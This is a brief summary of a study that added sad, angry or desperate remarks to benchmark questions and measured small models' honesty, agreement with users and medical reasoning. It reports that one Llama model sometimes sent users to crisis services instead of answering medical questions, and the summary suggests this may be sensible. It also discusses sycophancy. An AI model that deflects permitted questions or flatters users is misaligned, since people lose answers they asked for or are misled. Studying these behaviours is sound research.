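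Emotional remarks in a question can improve a model's behaviour in some ways and worsen it in others. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions, producing 13,312 new ones. One arithmetic question about typing speeds ended with "I feel lost in a dark void". Across six versions of two small models, the remarks made the models more honest under pressure and slightly less likely to agree with users, but scores on medical reasoning fell in five of the six.

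The largest fall, from 43% to 29%, was in a Llama model that the researchers hadn't trained. It sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering the medical question. The automatic marking counted this as a failure, but it might be a sensible response to someone who has just described despair. A person should read some of the responses marked as failures before a developer trains that behaviour out of a model.

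The conversations in *FIGS* suggest that a test should include some upset users who are right. If every user in the test is mistaken, a model that corrects everybody would do well, and the developer wouldn't discover that it also argues with people who deserve support.
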